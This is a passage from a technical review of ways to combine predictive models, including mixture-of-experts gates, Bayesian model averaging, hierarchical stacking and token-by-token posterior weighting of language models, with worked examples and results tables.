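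A small example shows the advantage of a gate over constant weights. Classifiers that split the line at one point, with either side labelled 1, have a VC dimension of 2. Two of them with a hard gate can give four points along the line the labels 1, 0, 1, 0, because the gate divides the line in the middle and each expert splits its own half. Two such classifiers with constant weights cannot, because their combined output can change only at the two split points and this labelling needs three changes.

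The general bounds do not prove such a gap, because the lower bound for MoEs can be smaller than the upper bound for ensembles. With four members of VC dimension 4, the hard-gated MoE has a VC dimension of at least 16, but the full formula allows the ensemble up to about 220. Rushing adds that ensembles often fall well below their bound and sometimes have no more capacity than a single member. The ensemble bound also does not strictly cover a BMA over infinitely many parameter settings, though analysts usually approximate one with a finite number of draws.

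### Rushing's two experiments

Rushing's first experiment fits linear regressions to data from polynomials of degree 1 to 5 with a little noise added. Each degree has 10,000 training points and 2,000 test points. The BMA is a Bayesian linear regression, which averages over all straight lines, weighted by their posterior probability. The MoEs have two to four linear regressions, and their gate gives weight to the best two on each query. The MoEs matched or beat the BMA at every degree. The gap was largest on the higher-degree polynomials for the MoEs with more experts.

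BMA could not fit the curved data, because an average of straight lines is itself a straight line, whatever the weights. The degree-2 polynomial, described in Rushing's 2024 preprint, is 2x² + 3x − 1 for x between −2 and 1, and the best straight line leaves about 71% of its variance unexplained. The experiment shows that weights must vary with the query for a combination of straight lines to follow a curve. It provides little evidence about posterior weights in particular, because constant weights fitted to the data would also fail.

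In the second experiment, a classification task, Rushing generated points around a polynomial in the plane and labelled them by whether they lay above or below it. A polynomial classifier of degree m has a VC dimension of (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 in the plane, so raising the degree from 1 to 8 raises the capacity needed from 3 to 45. The MoEs combined two to four logistic regressions, each of which separates the classes with a straight line. Two BMAs averaged over logistic regressions, using 16 draws from different approximations to the posterior.

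At a dimension of 3, where a straight line is enough, the BMAs and MoEs performed about equally well. As the dimension rose, the BMAs' accuracy fell to only modestly better than chance. The MoEs stayed accurate, though the version with two experts declined somewhat. Log loss followed the same pattern.

This result does not separate the effect of the gate from the effect of joint training. With 10,000 points, the posterior draws are likely to be similar, so their average has a nearly straight boundary. But a weighted sum of very different logistic regressions can have a curved boundary. If the regressions are trained together, the sum is a small neural network, even when its weights are constant. Rushing did not include a constant-weight network of this kind in the comparison.

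Both experiments compare jointly trained experts with an average over a model class that cannot fit the data, an extreme M-open problem. Rushing himself calls the comparison "apples-to-oranges" and expects the MoE's advantage to disappear if the BMA averages over the right type of models, such as polynomials of the right degree. He considers it premature to conclude that MoE is better, suggests using BMA inside the experts and the gate, and leaves open whether the extra capacity leads to overfitting.

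### What carries over to frozen models

Rushing's proof uses new experts for every labelling, which is impossible if the experts are frozen. A gate still enlarges the set of functions the model can represent, and the increase is easy to calculate for two frozen binary classifiers.

Suppose the combination predicts whichever answer has a pooled probability above 0.5. With constant weights, raising the weight on model 1 from 0 to 1 flips each query's prediction at most once. Two queries can therefore receive at most three of the four possible labellings, so constant weights have a VC dimension of at most 1. A hard gate that chooses between the models with a linear function of d features can have a VC dimension of d + 1, or 21 with 20 features.

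The gate can affect the combined prediction only on queries where the models disagree. With three or more possible answers, pooling can sometimes produce the right answer when both models are wrong. If two models give probabilities of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45, 0.50), neither ranks the middle answer first, but their equal-weight average does. This works because both models already gave that answer substantial probability. A gate can improve how the models' predictions are combined, but it cannot add information that all the models lack.

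### Experiments that vary joint training

Wang and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks trained independently with ensembles trained together. They used networks with hidden layers of only two or four units, so that none could solve its task alone. The tasks were to separate two-dimensional points arranged in spirals and to recognise handwritten digits. The independently trained ensemble had the lowest accuracy on both. The best jointly trained ensembles did about as well as a single larger network, and the best one on digits reached 94.8%.

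These ensembles had equal weights and no gate, so the gain came from training the members to work together. Wang and colleagues averaged the networks' raw scores before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to an equally weighted log-linear pool. The joint training therefore rewarded cooperation instead of the specialisation that Jacobs and colleagues wanted. The networks were small and probably underfit, so they had much to gain from the extra capacity, and large pretrained models may gain less.

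Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-3-8B to answer multiple-choice and yes/no questions that require common sense. They used adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a fixed model. Eight jointly trained adapters scored about 89% on average across eight tests, compared with about 87% for eight independently trained ones. More than half of this gain came from one test of yes/no questions. However, the joint version averaged the adapters' outputs while the independent version averaged their parameters, and joint training also took eight times as much computation.

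Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, measure how much the gate contributes when the experts are trained jointly. They trained small networks on two image tasks and two numerical prediction tasks, either with fixed equal weights or with one or more gates. Learned weights lowered the validation loss relative to equal weights on all four tasks. On house-number images, adding one gate lowered the loss by about 20%. Averaging the weights from several gates helped only mildly, lowering the loss by up to about another 10% on three of the tasks. The gate therefore helps even when the experts are trained together, though fitted constant weights might have achieved part of the gain.

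In *Mixture of experts surrogate model for the homogenization of open-porous materials*, Klawonn, Lanser and colleagues (2026) directly compare fitting only the gate with training the gate and experts together. They wanted a fast substitute for simulations of how materials such as aerogels respond to deformation. They generated 250 microscopic structures and trained a separate network on 100,000 simulated deformations of each. They then chose ten networks whose training data differed as much as possible and fitted a gate to combine them. The gate took as input ten numbers describing a structure, such as its porosity and average pore size.

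They tested the combinations on 50 structures that had played no part in training.

| Training after the experts were fitted | Experts | Mean squared error on new structures |
|---|---|---|
| Gate only, experts frozen | 10 | 0.287 |
| Gate only, experts frozen | 20 | 0.316 |
| Gate and experts together | 10 | 0.317 |

Joint training gave a lower error on the training data but a higher error on new structures. It also concentrated the weights, with one expert receiving about 0.7 of the total on average. Klawonn and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the number of experts.

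The gate was fitted on 1.8 million examples, but these came from only 250 structures, so it had only 250 different inputs to learn from. Freezing the experts left fewer parameters that could overfit to those structures. The loss was also the error of the combined prediction, which encourages experts to compensate for each other's errors. The result is good evidence for freezing experts that are already specialised, but it does not test the log loss that Jacobs and colleagues preferred.

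### FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a compromise between separate and joint training. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed it for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without sharing their data. Its experts are sub-networks inside each layer rather than whole models, and a gate chooses among them for every token.

The organisations all start from the same public model with seven billion parameters. Each one copies some of the model's sub-networks and trains the copies as experts on its own data, alongside the frozen public originals. It also trains a vector that the gate uses to score those experts, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Because every organisation trains its experts to work with the same frozen originals, the experts also work together reasonably well when Ai2 combines them in one model. Ai2 can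 then tune the gate on public text that resembles the private data.

Shi and colleagues first tested this with public web text and three other datasets, covering mathematics, code and educational text. The scores are averages over eight groups of tests, and higher is better.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Mathematics model alone | 42.5 |
| Equal averaging of parameters | 39.6 |
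| Weighted averaging of parameters | 42.2 |
| Sending each query to one model (better of two classifiers) | 40.8 |
| Weighted averaging of outputs | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without coordinated training | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo without gate tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Jointly trained MoE, same training compute | 46.3 |
| Jointly trained MoE, twice the compute and all the data | 51.5 |

Removing coordinated training made the largest difference, lowering the score from 46.7 to 38.8, below that of the mathematics model alone. FlexOlmo beat the jointly trained MoE that used the same compute, but not the one trained on all the data. With eight datasets and a wider set of tests, FlexOlmo scored 52.4 and weighted averaging of outputs scored 47.6.

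Most of FlexOlmo's lead over output averaging in the four-dataset test came from mathematics, where it scored 50.7 against 21.2. Without mathematics, FlexOlmo averaged 47.4 and output averaging 46.5, and output averaging was better on code. With eight datasets, the lead was broader, and FlexOlmo was about 2.8 points ahead without mathematics.

The output averaging method is Branch-Train-Merge, which weights models according to the probability each assigns to the query text. With equal priors, these are tempered posterior weights based on the query alone, rather than fitted constants or posterior weights based on labelled answers. FlexOlmo differs from this method in more than the weighting rule, because the models whose outputs were averaged had been trained without coordination, and FlexOlmo can choose different experts at each layer.

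The same table allows a closer comparison of weighting rules, because output averaging and sending each query to one model used the same separately trained models. Output averaging scored higher overall, 43.4 against 40.8. On mathematics, however, it scored only 21.2, while sending each query to one model scored 41.5 and the mathematics model alone scored 50.4. The likelihood of the query text was evidently a poor guide to which model could solve the problem. The hard gate that chose one model per query was a language model prompted to classify queries by subject, and it was not fitted to labelled examples of which model answered best.

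## Putting a posterior on weights that depend on the query

Most gates described so far, such as the one Gong and colleagues fit, use a single setting of their parameters. A Bayesian gate instead averages the weights over a posterior on the settings, which usually makes the weights less extreme. Suppose that on some query, the gate's score for model 1 minus its score for model 2 has a normal posterior with mean 2. If many labelled queries resemble this one, the standard deviation is close to zero and model 1 gets a weight of 0.88. If few do and the standard deviation is 2, its average weight is about 0.78.

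### A prior on the gate

Waterhouse, MacKay and Robinson put normal priors on the parameters of both the gates and the experts in *Bayesian Methods for Mixtures of Experts* (1995). They approximated the posterior by variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Their main test was to predict each year's sunspot activity from that of the previous twelve years. The model, a tree of gates eight levels deep with linear experts, had 4,992 parameters for 209 training examples.

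The tree fitted by maximum likelihood had a normalised squared error of 0.052 on its training years, but 0.162 on 1921–1955 and 0.41 on 1956–1979. The Bayesian version had a higher training error, 0.079, but much lower test errors, 0.089 and 0.26. The Bayesian treatment thus limited overfitting in a very large model. A mixture of only seven experts did almost as well, at 0.089 and 0.27, when held-out data were used to decide when to stop training.

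Waterhouse and colleagues found that the prior on the gates and inferring the noise level both mattered, while the prior on the linear experts had little effect. This is encouraging for frozen candidates, where only the gate is left to fit, although Waterhouse and colleagues trained the experts and gates together.

A posterior on the gate does not change how the experts' predictions are combined. Where one regime gradually changes into another, a linear pool can have two peaks even though the data have one. *CoCoAFusE* (Raffa Ugolini, Tanelli and Breschi, 2025) avoids this by also letting the experts' means and variances merge.

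### Hierarchical stacking

*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* applies the same idea to models that analysts have already fitted separately. In the simplest case the queries fall into groups, such as patients from different hospitals. Each model k has a score sⱼₖ in each group j, and the softmax function turns a group's scores into weights. One model's score stays at zero in every group, because adding the same number to all the scores changes nothing. The other scores have the prior

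sⱼₖ ~ Normal(μₖ, σₖ²)

where μₖ is the model's typical score and σₖ measures how much its score varies between groups. Both have priors of their own, and the analyst infers them together with the scores. The likelihood is stacking's product of sums, with each group's weights in place of the constant ones.

If every σₖ is zero, all groups share the same weights and the method is ordinary stacking. If every σₖ is very large, each group gets its own separate stacking fit. Values in between give partial pooling, where each group borrows from the others to the extent that its own data are thin. With a normal approximation, the estimated score in one group is

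s ≈ (ŝ/v + μ/σ²) / (1/v + 1/σ²)

Here ŝ is the score that best fits the group's own data, and v is its sampling variance, which is roughly inversely proportional to the number of queries in the group.

As an example, two models have typical weights of 0.708 and 0.292, so μ is 0.887, and σ is 1. In one hospital, the local data alone give model 1 a weight of 0.95, which corresponds to a score of 2.94. If that score has a standard error of 2, partial pooling reduces the weight to 0.79. With sixteen times as many queries, the standard error is 0.5 and the weight is 0.93. The lower weight limits rare large losses. If model 1 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 and model 2 gives it 0.5, the log loss is 3.7 nats with a weight of 0.95 and 2.2 nats with a weight of 0.79.

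The analyst can infer σ from the data instead of choosing it by hand. If separate fits in many groups would give similar weights, the posterior favours a small σ, which pulls the groups' weights closer together. With only two or three groups, the data carry little information about σ, so its posterior depends largely on its prior.

For numerical features of the query, the score becomes either a weighted sum of the features, with priors on the coefficients, or a smooth random function called a Gaussian process. When the weights must be fitted on the same data used to train the candidates, the method uses leave-one-out probabilities, as stacking does.

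*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* illustrates gains over constant weights in applied tests that include a survey of whether households in Bangladesh would switch wells to avoid arsenic, a Gaussian process regression, and polls for a US presidential election. The election example also shows why a prior might correlate groups, since a state with few polls can then borrow mainly from similar states.

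The paper also shows that stacking itself helps most when different models do well on different inputs. A simple bound on how much a gate could add in that situation comes from the table of candidate probabilities. Let ρₖ be the share of labelled queries on which model k gave the correct answer the highest probability. Constant weights equal to these shares give every correct answer at least ρₖ times the probability from the model that did best on it. No gate can beat that best model on any query, so on those queries the gain of any gate over the best constant weights is at most

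−Σₖ ρₖ ln ρₖ

nats per query. If two models each do best half the time, the limit is 0.693 nats, against an actual gain of 0.224 in the running two-model example. If one of them does best on 95% of queries, the limit falls to 0.20 nats, and a real gate will get only part of it.

### Input adaptive BMA

Input adaptive BMA, a method from October 2025, puts the posterior on a random selector, a function that maps each possible query to one candidate. Ordinary BMA is the special case where the selector must map every query to the same candidate.

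The weight of model k on a query x is the posterior probability that the selector assigns x to model k, and the prediction is the linear pool with those weights. If all selectors were equally probable under the prior and their choices were independent across queries, past answers would give no information about which model to trust on a new query. The method therefore needs a prior that makes the choices on different queries dependent.

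Part of the connection comes from the prior, pₖ(x), which depends on the training inputs and the new query but not on any labels. This prior follows *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025), which aimed to improve uncertainty estimates for inputs unlike the training data. It favours candidates whose predictions at the query are less confident. This is sensible for unfamiliar queries, where a confident model may be wrong, but it also penalises a model whose confidence is justified.

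The rest comes from a neural network that takes the query and returns approximate posterior weights qₖ(x). Because its parameters are the same for all queries, labels for one query affect the weights on similar ones. For each labelled query, training maximises

Σₖ qₖ(x) ln fₖ(y|x) − λ Σₖ qₖ(x) ln(qₖ(x)/pₖ(x))

The first sum is the expected log probability of the answer when one candidate, drawn at random according to the weights, makes the prediction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the weights equal the prior and grows as they move away from it. The standard variational objective has λ = 1, but the developers tuned λ for each task.

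An ordinary gate maximises ln Σₖ gₖfₖ instead, and the difference affects the weights even with unlimited data. If the network is flexible enough, the solution at each query is

qₖ(x) ∝ pₖ(x) exp(E[ln fₖ(y|x)]/λ)

where E denotes the mean over the answers that occur for that query. In the two-model example with equal priors and λ = 1, model 1 gets a weight of 0.9/1.4 = 0.643 on type A queries, and model 2 gets 0.8/1.3 = 0.615 on type B. These are the weights Bayes' rule gives after a single answer of the relevant type. More data make the network's estimates more accurate but do not sharpen the weights, since every additional answer brings another KL term with it. The mean log loss is 0.329 nats, compared with 0.388 for the best constant weights and 0.164 for a perfect gate.

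Setting λ to 0.1 is equivalent to counting each answer ten times. The weights on the better model rise to 0.997 and 0.991, and the loss falls to 0.167. A smaller λ also limits the influence of the prior. If the prior gives model 2, the less confident candidate on a type A query, twice the probability of model 1, the weight on model 1 falls from 0.643 to 0.474 at λ = 1. Model 2 then gets the larger share even though it is uninformative. At λ = 0.1, the weight on model 1 falls only from 0.997 to 0.994.

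The method comes with a guarantee relative to any fixed rule that names one candidate per query. If the rule names j*(x), then on average

log loss of the combination ≤ log loss of the rule + mean of −ln qⱼ*₍ₓ₎(x)

The last term is a penalty for putting less than full weight on the model the rule selects. The proof uses the same step as the proof of BMA's guarantee, so the inequality also holds for an ordinary gate or for equal weights. With equal weights on four models, the penalty is 1.39 nats on every query.

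BMA's guarantee includes a single penalty of ln(1/πₖ) for the whole sequence of answers. Here the penalty recurs at each query and shrinks only if the weights come to agree with the rule. The bound can also be loose. At λ = 1 in the two-model example, it is 0.628 nats, nearly twice the actual loss of 0.329. The inequality therefore confirms that a good set of query-dependent weights will predict well, but it doesn't show that the variational method finds one.

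### BMA against a gate on the same candidates

The experiments compare input adaptive BMA with classical BMA and a maximum-likelihood gate, which the paper labels a mixture of experts. All the methods combine the same separately trained candidates. On four standard datasets, each of five simple candidates used only some of the columns, which made their errors more varied. The table gives means, with standard deviations across ten runs in brackets. R² is the share of the variance in the answers that the predictions explain.

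| Method | Bike-sharing, R² | California housing, R² | Credit-g, accuracy | Spambase, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.706 (0.022) | 0.772 (0.022) | 0.634 (0.036) | 0.699 (0.110) |
| Equal weights | 0.752 (0.010) | 0.840 (0.018) | 0.676 (0.029) | 0.702 (0.094) |
| BMA | 0.774 (0.014) | 0.812 (0.017) | 0.648 (0.036) | 0.760 (0.024) |
| Maximum-likelihood gate | 0.706 (0.022) | 0.778 (0.024) | 0.624 (0.036) | 0.760 (0.035) |
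| Hierarchical stacking | 0.752 (0.010) | 0.840 (0.018) | 0.682 (0.039) | 0.646 (0.132) |
| Input adaptive BMA | 0.794 (0.010) | 0.844 (0.014) | 0.684 (0.047) | 0.764 (0.032) |

BMA clearly beat the gate on the two regression tasks. On the loan-applicant dataset credit-g, BMA's lead of 0.024 is about one and a half standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. On spambase the two were equally accurate, but the gate was better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.095, against 0.169 for BMA.

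Equal weights, which require no fitting, beat both BMA and the gate on half the datasets (California housing and credit-g). They also beat the gate on bike-sharing.

Input adaptive BMA had the highest mean on all four, but on three of them its lead over the next best method was 0.004 or less, well within the variation between runs. Its lead was larger on bike-sharing, where the second-best method was a much simpler one that weights each candidate by its accuracy on the 50 training rows closest to the query. That method scored 0.781 and took about one second to run, compared with 30 seconds for input adaptive BMA.

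The credit-g scores are also low in absolute terms. In both the full dataset and the test rows, 70% of applicants are good risks, so predicting "good" for everyone would be right 70% of the time, and no method in the table reached that. The developers had balanced the classes in the training rows, which makes the candidates predict "bad" too often on the test rows. Part of the difference between methods may therefore reflect how they handle this mismatch.

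The developers also ran a simulation and two larger case studies, one on credit-card fraud and one on the response of cancer cells to drugs. In the simulation, half the points follow a straight-line rule and half a circular one, with candidates suited to each. Input adaptive BMA was the most accurate method in all three, ahead of BMA and the gate. For the drug study, they had picked the 40 drugs whose effects differed most between cancer sites, and weights that vary with the query can help most on this kind of data.

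### Weights fitted to the candidates' own training data

All these experiments used the same rows to train the candidates and to fit the weights, which rewards memorisation and is a serious problem for a gate.

The candidates for the two regression tasks included a nearest-neighbour model, which averages the target values of the three closest training rows and gives closer rows more weight. When the query is itself a training row, its distance to itself is zero, so the model returns the correct answer unless other rows have identical inputs. Fully grown decision trees have much the same flaw. A gate fitted on the candidates' training rows will therefore give the most weight to the candidate that memorises best, wherever the query lies.

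The results are consistent with this. On bike-sharing, the gate's mean and standard deviation match those of the best single model to three decimal places, which suggests the gate put nearly all its weight on one candidate. In the drug study, the developers found that the gate overweighted a neural network and a set of boosted trees, even on cases where other candidates did better. Both are flexible models that can fit their training data closely.

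BMA's weights came from the training rows as well, so the comparison doesn't test the frozen-model recipe. BMA's success on bike-sharing is also hard to explain. With about 14,000 training rows, the posterior weights would normally concentrate on one candidate, and BMA would match that candidate's score, yet BMA scored 0.774 and the best single model scored 0.706. Either the weights stayed spread out, or the model chosen as best was not the best on the test rows.

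Input adaptive BMA has some protection against memorisation. The KL term keeps the weights near a prior that uses no labels and gives less weight to confident candidates, which often include the most overfitted ones. λ was 0.1 for the two classification tasks, 0.8 for bike-sharing and 3.0 for California housing. The gate had no comparable penalty and used the same settings on all four tasks. The advantage of input adaptive BMA might shrink if every method learned its weights from held-out rows.

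The version of hierarchical stacking in this comparison was also at a disadvantage, because it used training rows instead of the leave-one-out probabilities used in the original method. Its scores on both regression tasks match those of equal weights to three decimals, so its weights probably barely moved from their starting point.

At most, this shows that BMA can do better than the gate when both learn from rows the candidates have memorised. Rushing's experiments favoured the gate, but the experts were trained jointly and BMA was restricted to models too simple for the data. Neither comparison fits both BMA and the gate to frozen candidates' answers on rows outside their training data.

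### Choosing time-series models by their own uncertainty

Bayesian methods can also use the uncertainty in each candidate model's parameters to guide the choice of models. Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026) do this in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* for time series such as sound recordings, motor torque and electricity use. Their candidates are 17 encoders, networks that turn a stretch of a series into a list of numbers. They trained the encoders separately on four source datasets, and each encoder has an approximate posterior over its parameters.

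One method measures an encoder's uncertainty on new data by drawing several parameter settings from its posterior and computing how much the output varies between draws. Dividing this by the encoder's uncertainty on its source data gives a ratio rₘ. The method selects the encoders with the lowest ratios and weights them in proportion to 1/rₘ. Suppose one encoder's uncertainty rises from 0.20 on its source data to 0.30 on the new data, and another's rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Their ratios are 1.5 and 1.25, so the second gets the larger weight, 0.545, although its raw uncertainty is higher.

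The system calculates the weights without labels, once per incoming dataset, so they are the same for every query in that dataset. They are also not posterior probabilities of the encoders. The system brings the encoders' outputs to a common scale and length, takes their weighted sum, and passes it to a forecasting network trained on labelled examples. It therefore combines internal representations instead of predictive distributions.

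A ratio above one is also a sign that the data are unfamiliar to that encoder. This sign is visible only in the ratios, because it is lost when they are converted to weights. Ratios of 15 and 12.5 give the same weights as 1.5 and 1.25, even though the first pair suggests that neither encoder is suitable.

Toure and colleagues compared this rule with one that selects encoders whose source data have similar summary statistics, such as the mean and the correlation between neighbouring points. Across seven incoming datasets, the two rules had similar squared errors. Uncertainty-based selection lowered the average log loss from 0.907 to 0.836 nats and the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.072. Its 90% intervals contained the true value 89.0% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the other rule. The rules differed in both the encoders they selected and the weights they assigned, so the gain could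 come from either.

The uncertainty ratios were better for choosing a useful shortlist of encoders than for ranking the encoders within it. The shortlisted encoders that reconstructed the incoming series most accurately did not consistently give the best forecasts. Low parameter uncertainty means that an encoder's output is stable across posterior draws, but that output can still omit information needed for the forecast.

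Keeping a posterior for every candidate took little storage. Toure and colleagues restrict each layer's parameters to a compact form, so the Bayesian encoders take 63.8% less storage than ordinary ones, even with the uncertainties included. The complete system had an average squared error of 0.390, compared with 0.396 for ensembles of five networks that used almost fourteen times as many parameters.

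## Weighting language models token by token

A language model writes text one token at a time. Every token already in a prompt can therefore serve as a labelled answer, and a user can compute posterior weights from the prompt alone. After the tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the weight of model k is its prior times the product of the probabilities it gave to those tokens, rescaled so that the weights sum to one:

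wₖ(x₁…xₜ) = πₖ fₖ(x₁…xₜ) / Σⱼ πⱼ fⱼ(x₁…xₜ), where fₖ(x₁…xₜ) = Πₛ fₖ(xₛ|x₁…xₛ₋₁)

Suppose two models with equal priors predict three tokens. Model 1 gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05, and model 2 gives each of them 0.1. The products are 0.003 and 0.001, so the weights after all three tokens are 0.75 and 0.25. Model 1's weight rose to 0.667 after the first token and 0.857 after the second, then fell because model 2 gave the third token a higher probability. If the models give a fourth token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, their weighted average is 0.325.

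This is BMA with the context as the data. Each prompt is a new dataset, so the weights vary with the query, as a gate's do, but there is no gate to train. In terms of the bag of dice, we draw a model once per text and use it for every token in that text. The prior πₖ is the share of texts that come from model k.

### One draw per text or one draw per token

Averaging the models' distributions over whole texts gives the mixture

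P(x₁…xₙ) = Σₖ πₖ fₖ(x₁…xₙ)

The probability of the next token is the mixture's probability for the text with that token, divided by its probability for the text without it:

P(xₜ₊₁|x₁…xₜ) = Σₖ πₖ fₖ(x₁…xₜ) fₖ(xₜ₊₁|x₁…xₜ) / Σⱼ πⱼ fⱼ(x₁…xₜ) = Σₖ wₖ(x₁…xₜ) fₖ(xₜ₊₁|x₁…xₜ)

The last expression is the linear pool with the changing posterior weights. Using those weights at every token is therefore the same as averaging the models' probabilities for whole texts with the prior weights.

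Using the same weights at every token gives a different distribution, Πₜ Σₖ πₖ fₖ(xₜ|x₁…xₜ₋₁), which corresponds to drawing a new model for each token. In the three-token example, equal constant weights give the text a probability of 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.00225, while the whole-text mixture gives it 0.002. Text generated with constant weights can still be coherent, because each model conditions on all the preceding tokens, including those drawn from other models.

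The same distinction appears in *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026), which concerns statistical marks hidden in generated text. With one draw per document, the document's probability is a linear function of the mixing weight, so an analyst who is unsure of that weight can use its expected value. With a new draw at each of n positions, the probability is generally a polynomial of degree n, and the expected weight is no longer enough to calculate it. In one test with a single draw, the average posterior weight on the correct description of the text rose from 0.5 to 0.92 within 50 tokens and to 0.99 by 200.

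*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an answer is drawn from a whole-text mixture with fixed weights, its chance of being correct is the weighted average of the models' own chances, so it can't exceed that of the best model. Weights that depend on the prompt can still beat the best single model over a set of prompts by favouring different models on different prompts. The result doesn't cover constant weights applied at each token, because those define a different distribution.

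### Texts in which the best model changes

Posterior weight concentrates on one model over a long text, as it does with any large dataset. If one model's mean log loss is 0.1 nats per token lower than another's, the odds in its favor reach about 22,000 to 1 after 100 tokens. This is a problem when a document moves from prose to code, or when one model is better only on certain tokens.

*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) describes a text compressor that clearly shows the second problem. A compressor uses fewer bits for a token to which it assigned a higher probability, so the size of the compressed file measures log loss. Nacrith pools a small language model with an n-gram model, which predicts from counts of short token sequences earlier in the same document. The language model starts with a weight of 0.85, and the system updates the weights after each token by Bayes' rule, with a learning rate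 that acts like tempering. The n-gram model's weight fell to nearly zero within a few dozen tokens.

The n-gram model was still useful on repeated phrases. Nacrith uses a separate rule that relies on the n-gram model alone whenever the entropy of that model's prediction is below 1.5 bits, which is in effect a hard gate with one threshold. Adding the n-gram model and this rule reduced the compressed size of a one-megabyte sample of Wikipedia from 1.285 to 0.897 bits per byte. Tacconelli attributes the n-gram model's entire contribution to the gate, because the Bayesian weights had removed the model everywhere else. The weights therefore needed to vary from token to token within a single document.

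Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share algorithm, published in 1998, lets the best model change. In one simple form, each Bayesian update for K models is followed by the step

wₖ ← (1 − α)wₖ + α/K

This corresponds to a hidden model that is redrawn with probability α at each token and otherwise stays the same. At α = 0 the method is BMA with equal priors, and at α = 1 it weights the models equally at every token.

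In a document with 1,000 tokens of prose followed by 1,000 tokens of code, model 1 might be better by 0.1 nats per token on the prose and model 2 by 0.5 nats per token on the code. Under BMA, model 1 leads by 100 nats when the code begins, so model 2 needs 200 tokens to catch up. With α = 0.01, neither weight falls below 0.005, so model 2 overtakes within nine tokens.

The proof of BMA's guarantee carries over if sequences of models take the place of single models. Over n tokens, the total log loss of fixed share exceeds that of any sequence with m switches by at most

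ln K + m ln(K/α) − (n − m − 1) ln(1 − α + α/K)

In the example, this method's log loss is at most 16 nats higher than that of switching at exactly the right token, compared with about 101 nats higher for BMA. About 10 of those 16 nats come from reserving probability for switches that never happen. A smaller α reduces that loss but makes the weights respond more slowly, so users can choose the α that gives the lowest log loss on other texts.

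### DEMix, Branch-Train-Merge and C-BTM

This line of research first used posterior weights for language models in work on text domains, such as court opinions or medical papers. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained a model with a separate set of sub-networks, or experts, for each of eight domains. The experts share the model's other parameters, so they are not fully separate models. At test time, the system applies Bayes' rule to the text so far to estimate its domain.

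Gururangan and colleagues tried three priors. The first gave every domain the same probability. The second was a moving average of the posteriors from earlier stretches of text, which lets the weights follow a change of topic, much as fixed share does. They estimated the third from about 100,000 tokens of the target domain and then kept it fixed. The table gives the average perplexity of their largest models on eight domains that were not in the training data.

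| Method | Perplexity on unseen domains |
|---|---|
| Best single expert for each domain | 21.1 |
| Equal weights at every token | 20.1 |
| Posterior weights, equal priors | 18.7 |
| Posterior weights, moving-average prior | 17.1 |
| Posterior weights, prior estimated beforehand | 17.0 |
| Ordinary model trained on balanced data | 17.1 |

Posterior weights clearly beat equal weights, by about 0.17 nats per token with the best prior, but at this size they only matched an ordinary model. They did much better with the smallest models, at 21.4 against 25.3.

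The reported gain from a better prior, about 0.095 nats per token, is too large for an exact whole-text mixture. No prior can give a domain more than eight times the probability that equal priors give it, so changing the prior can improve the log loss by at most ln 8, or 2.08 nats, per text. That is 0.002 nats per token for the 1,024-token sequences in these experiments. DEMix must have computed something different, perhaps because it applies the weights to the experts' outputs inside the network instead of to their final predictions.

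*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) removed the shared parameters. It copied a partly trained model once for each domain, trained every copy separately and combined their predictions using posterior weights, again with a prior estimated beforehand. With models of 1.3 billion parameters, average perplexity over 16 domains was 14.6, compared with 15.6 for DEMix and 16.3 for an ordinary model. All three used similar amounts of training compute, but the combined model runs up to eight copies to predict each token.

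Specialisation mattered more than the number of models. When Li and colleagues trained the copies on random splits of the same data, the ensemble's perplexity was 18.9, worse than the ordinary model's.

They also compared several ways of using the weights on the eight training domains.

| Method | Perplexity on training domains |
|---|---|
| Equal averaging of parameters | 18.0 |
| Ordinary model | 14.2 |
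| Single expert with the highest posterior weight | 13.8 |
| Averaging of parameters with posterior weights | 13.4 |
| Averaging of predictions with posterior weights | 13.0 |

Pooling predictions beat choosing one expert per domain by about 0.06 nats per token. The poor result for equal weights came from averaging parameters, so it is weak evidence about averaging predictions. Averaging parameters can produce a network that barely works. Without the shared initial training, the averaged networks had perplexities in the thousands.

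With 64 domains, most of the posterior weight went to a few relevant experts. For tweets about COVID-19, the weight was 0.48 on the Twitter expert and 0.29 on one trained on recent news. Using only the four or eight experts with the highest weights reduced performance very little, but the user still has to run every expert on sample text first to find out which ones to keep.

*Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li et al., 2023) introduced C-BTM, the clustered successor to Branch-Train-Merge. C-BTM groups documents by their vocabulary and trains one expert on each group. At test time, an expert's weight is proportional to exp(−d²/T), where d is the distance between the current context and the centre of the expert's group, and T controls how evenly the weights spread. These are gate weights, not posterior probabilities, because they don't depend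 on how well any expert predicts the text. The gate comes from the clustering and isn't fitted to the experts' losses.

The system can compute the distances before running any experts, so it can run only the closest ones. Using two or four experts worked about as well as using all of them, and using one still outperformed a single model of the same size trained on all the data. These results show that the weights can be sparse, but not that distances are better than posterior probabilities.

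On classification tasks with eight worked examples in the prompt, using 16 experts gave an average accuracy of 69.9%, using four gave 68.8% and using one gave 65.4%. Gururangan and colleagues got better results by choosing experts by how well they did on example questions. Resemblance to an expert's training text was therefore an imperfect guide to how well that expert would do the task.

*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) merges the experts into one mixture-of-experts model and then trains that model further. This training updates the experts, which FlexOlmo's gate tuning keeps frozen.

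### Weights from the perplexity of the prompt

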